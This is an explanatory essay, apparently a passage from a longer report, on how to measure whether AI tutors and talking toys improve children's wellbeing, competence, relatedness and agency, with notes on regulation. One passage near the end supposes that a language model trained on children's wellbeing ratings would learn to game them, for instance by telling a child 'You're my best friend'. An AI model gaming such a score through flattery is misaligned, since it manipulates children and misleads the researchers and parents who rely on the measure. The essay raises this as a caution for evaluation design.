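*Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) starts from self-determination theory rather than from workshops. This psychological theory holds that people do well when they meet three basic needs: autonomy (acting willingly and in line with their own values), competence (feeling able and effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). The paper's METUX model (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) applies these needs to technology at several levels.

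For a girl with an AI maths tutor, the levels would look like this:

- Adoption: did she want the tutor, or did the school impose it?
- Interface: can she work the buttons?
- Task: does she feel able to finish the exercise?
- Behaviour: does she feel that she is getting better at maths?
- Life: does the tutor leave her freer, more capable and closer to people overall?

A sixth level, society, covers effects on everyone else, including people who don't use the product.

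The levels are useful because a product can meet a need at one level and frustrate it at another. Peters and colleagues describe addictive technology this way. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *METUX Scales* has a questionnaire for each of the first five levels. In a test with about 1,200 adults, 9% of TikTok users felt free when operating the app but felt that it limited their freedom in life as a whole. These people would have counted as successes in a satisfaction survey about the app's controls. How often people used a product was at most weakly related to whether it met their needs.

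The interface questionnaire adds much less. In the same test, scores for feeling competent with a product's controls correlated at 0.76 with System Usability Scale scores, so the two measure much the same thing.

A measure of how competent children feel needs to be paired with a test of their actual competence. The Turkish pupils who used GPT Tutor overestimated how much they had learned, which could have led them to stop revising too early. So for children's AI, Peters and colleagues seem wrong to argue that the three needs are always safe targets for designers because nobody can feel too competent or too connected.

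Relatedness has a worse problem, because the tablet study's definition includes "parasocial" connections, meaning one-sided bonds with game characters. A child who loves her talking toy fox and has stopped playing with her sister could therefore score well. Evaluators of AI toys should ask about people by name or role ("I feel close to my friends") and ask about the toy separately.

### Which questionnaires have researchers tested with children?

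The METUX scales have mostly been used with adults. *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* used them with students but left out relatedness, the need that matters most for a talking toy, because it was hard to tell which learning tools had a social side.

General questionnaires on the same three needs exist for children. Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues (2020), in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)*, describe a 24-item scale and a simpler version for primary school children, which also comes as a daily diary. *Assessing domain-general need fulfillment in children and adults* (2022) introduced another scale that uses the same items for all ages. It fitted the answers of 185 children aged 7 to 14 adequately and detected day-to-day changes in 84 children aged 8 to 10. Children whose needs were met reported higher well-being.

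| Questionnaire | Tested with | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| BPNSFS, simplified | Primary school children | The three needs in general |
| General Need Satisfaction and Frustration scale | Ages 7 to 14, and daily at 8 to 10 | The three needs in general |
| KIDSCREEN-27 | Children and adolescents in 13 European countries | Quality of life |
| METUX scales | Adults, including students | The effect of one product on the three needs |

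The tablet study used the BPNSFS and KIDSCREEN-27. Neither questionnaire mentions a product, which is an advantage in a trial. To fill in the METUX life questionnaire, a person has to judge how an app has changed her life, which means estimating Y₁ − Y₀ herself. Few adults can do that well, and a seven-year-old cannot. With a general questionnaire, the child only has to report how she feels, and researchers can estimate the app's effect by comparing her group's scores with the comparison group's.

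The disadvantage is that even a useful toy may barely change a score that also depends on school, friends and sleep, so a trial would need many children to detect the effect.

Very few well-being measures exist for children under seven. *Animated Scale* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) adapts two questionnaires on motivation and play for young children by simplifying the form of the questions and using animated faces as answers. This may help children understand the questions, but the questionnaires still measure their experience of the product, not their general well-being. For a four-year-old, counts of play and conversation are more trustworthy.

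### Meaning, regret and control

Adults can also say whether their time on an app was meaningful, whether they regret it, and whether they felt in control. These questions address the gap between impulse and reflection in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

There seems to be no validated version of these questions for young children, and it would be hard to write one. To regret an afternoon with a toy, a child has to imagine how else she could have spent the time, and the word "meaningful" is even more difficult. If her father has just told her off for playing too long, she may also give his opinion as her own.

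Control is easier to measure because an observer can see it. Suppose a six-year-old puts three picture cards on the table to show how many stories she wants, and the toy tells seven before she stops. That alone could mean the stories were better than she expected, so the researcher asks her to plan again the next day. If she puts down seven cards, she probably wanted the extra stories. If she puts down three again and hears seven again, something about the toy is probably making it hard to stop. Preschoolers planned their own playlists in the app Coco's Videos, which shows that children this young can make such plans. Nobody seems to have tested the second day's planning as a measure.

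### Agency and the Cooney Center's design aims

Control is one part of what researchers call agency, the ability to act on purpose and get the result one wants. *Agency in Child–AI Interaction* (Voysey, Vizgirda and colleagues, Interaction Design and Children conference, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of children and AI and found that researchers rarely define the word. Some treat agency as something children already have, others as something they need to develop. They took it as evidence of agency when children planned and regulated their own use of AI, asserted control over it, or criticised or redesigned it.

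These signs can mislead in the same way as minutes of use. The boy who tried one phrase after another to put his toy to sleep was asserting control over an AI, but he would have shown less of this kind of agency if the toy had obeyed him. Voysey and colleagues quote a definition of empowerment that avoids this problem, because it requires that a person has meaningful choices, can use them, and can get the desired result. An evaluator who follows it would count the commands that worked.

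The Joan Ganz Cooney Center proposes four design aims for children's AI. A relational product turns children towards the people around them. A pluralistic product introduces new ideas instead of reflecting a child's past behaviour. A developmental product gives less help as the child needs it less. An equity-oriented product gives children a say in how it interprets and uses what they reveal about themselves. The Center adds that children should be able to understand, at their own level, why the product responds as it does.

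The developmental aim is the easiest to measure. If a pupil needs four hints per problem in September and one in December, and she also scores higher on a test without the tutor, she needs less help because she has learned more. If the hints fall but her score doesn't rise, the tutor may just be giving fewer hints. Pluralism is much harder to measure, because a toy that annoyed children by changing the topic every minute would still score well on a count of topics.

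The Center cites no study for its claim that products built on such principles are "more engaging over time", but the trials with usage data partially support it. Pupils spent longer with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base, and families continued their sessions with the Jibo prototype for a month. Adults' preference for the relationship-seeking chatbot shrank over twenty sessions, which suggests that some of the cruder ways of attracting users become less effective over time.

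None of this evidence compares a developmental version of a children's product with an ordinary one over a year. A tutor whose help fades should also get less use eventually, which is in tension with the claim. A child who has learned to read, for example, no longer needs the reading robot. The claim is more plausible for a company's reputation, because the child's parents may buy its next product, but that would show up in sales rather than in minutes of use.

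### How a well-being score can go wrong

Children may rate their lives too highly, just as they do toys. A comparison group removes part of this bias, because children in both groups will tend to do so. But it doesn't help if most children start near the top of the scale, with little room to improve, or if children who have just had free use of a tablet for ten weeks feel they ought to sound happy.

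Half of the BPNSFS items describe a need being met and half describe it being frustrated. As with the System Usability Scale, this mix partly protects the scores from children who tend to agree with any statement. Some psychologists suspect that the two halves differ mainly because one is worded positively and the other negatively. If so, a company that reports both higher satisfaction and lower frustration may be reporting the same result twice.

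Companies could also learn to raise the score without helping children. The easiest way to raise the relatedness score is to have the toy say "You're my best friend". To raise the autonomy score, the toy could offer endless choices that make no difference, such as whether the dragon is red or blue. A language model trained on children's well-being ratings would probably learn to do the same, just as models trained on approval learn to flatter. It is safer to keep the questionnaire out of product development and let outside researchers use it occasionally.

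UNICEF sensibly lets designers concentrate on one or two outcomes, because a drawing app and a maths tutor serve different purposes. But that freedom also means a maker could test a useless toy on all six outcomes other than safety and inclusion, and advertise whichever came out significant by chance. Researchers should therefore name the outcome in advance, as in the Otto plan. For a tutor, the outcome should usually be competence, measured by an unaided test. For a talking toy, relationships or creativity would make more sense, and for a chatbot marketed as comforting children, emotions and relationships.

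UNICEF's condition that a product should harm none of the outcomes requires measuring all of them, not just those the product is meant to improve. With 63 children in each group, a comparison of final scores has a margin of error of about 0.35 standard deviations. An estimated difference of zero between the groups would therefore rule out a large harm to friendships, but not a small one.

### Who is asking for this evidence?

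Regulators and courts have mostly asked about harm. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for negative effects on children and how they make money from engagement. The answers could reveal what the companies measure, but the order doesn't require them to run trials.

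California's companion chatbot law, signed the following month, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. A company can comply without measuring whether children are better off.

UNICEF's 2021 policy guidance on AI for children urged developers to treat improved child well-being as a main test of a system's success. Both the guidance and RITEC are voluntary. According to UNICEF's *Responsible Innovation in Technology for Children (RITEC)*, the project now concentrates on getting the games industry to use its framework, through workshops and a network of designers.

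Most other guidance focuses mainly on privacy, bias and safety. The Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, analysed over 30 policy and advocacy documents on AI and children. Those three topics took up about 66% of the coverage, and effects on children's development about 19%.

The strongest pressure may come from the courts. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center reports that in 2026 juries for the first time found major platforms liable for features designed to maximise engagement at the expense of children's well-being, rather than for what other people had posted. These verdicts give companies a reason to drop features such as autoplay, but much less reason to measure whether their products benefit children. They may even discourage such studies, because a company that finds harm has produced evidence against itself. This is a reason for regulators to require the studies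 and for outsiders to run them.

Emily Goodacre, one of the Cambridge researchers, told JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, that AI toys should carry labels like those on food, with details of the training data, the safeguards and the language model. To learn what a toy does for a child, parents would also need the label to state the outcome that researchers tested, the ages of the children and the result compared with children who didn't have the toy.
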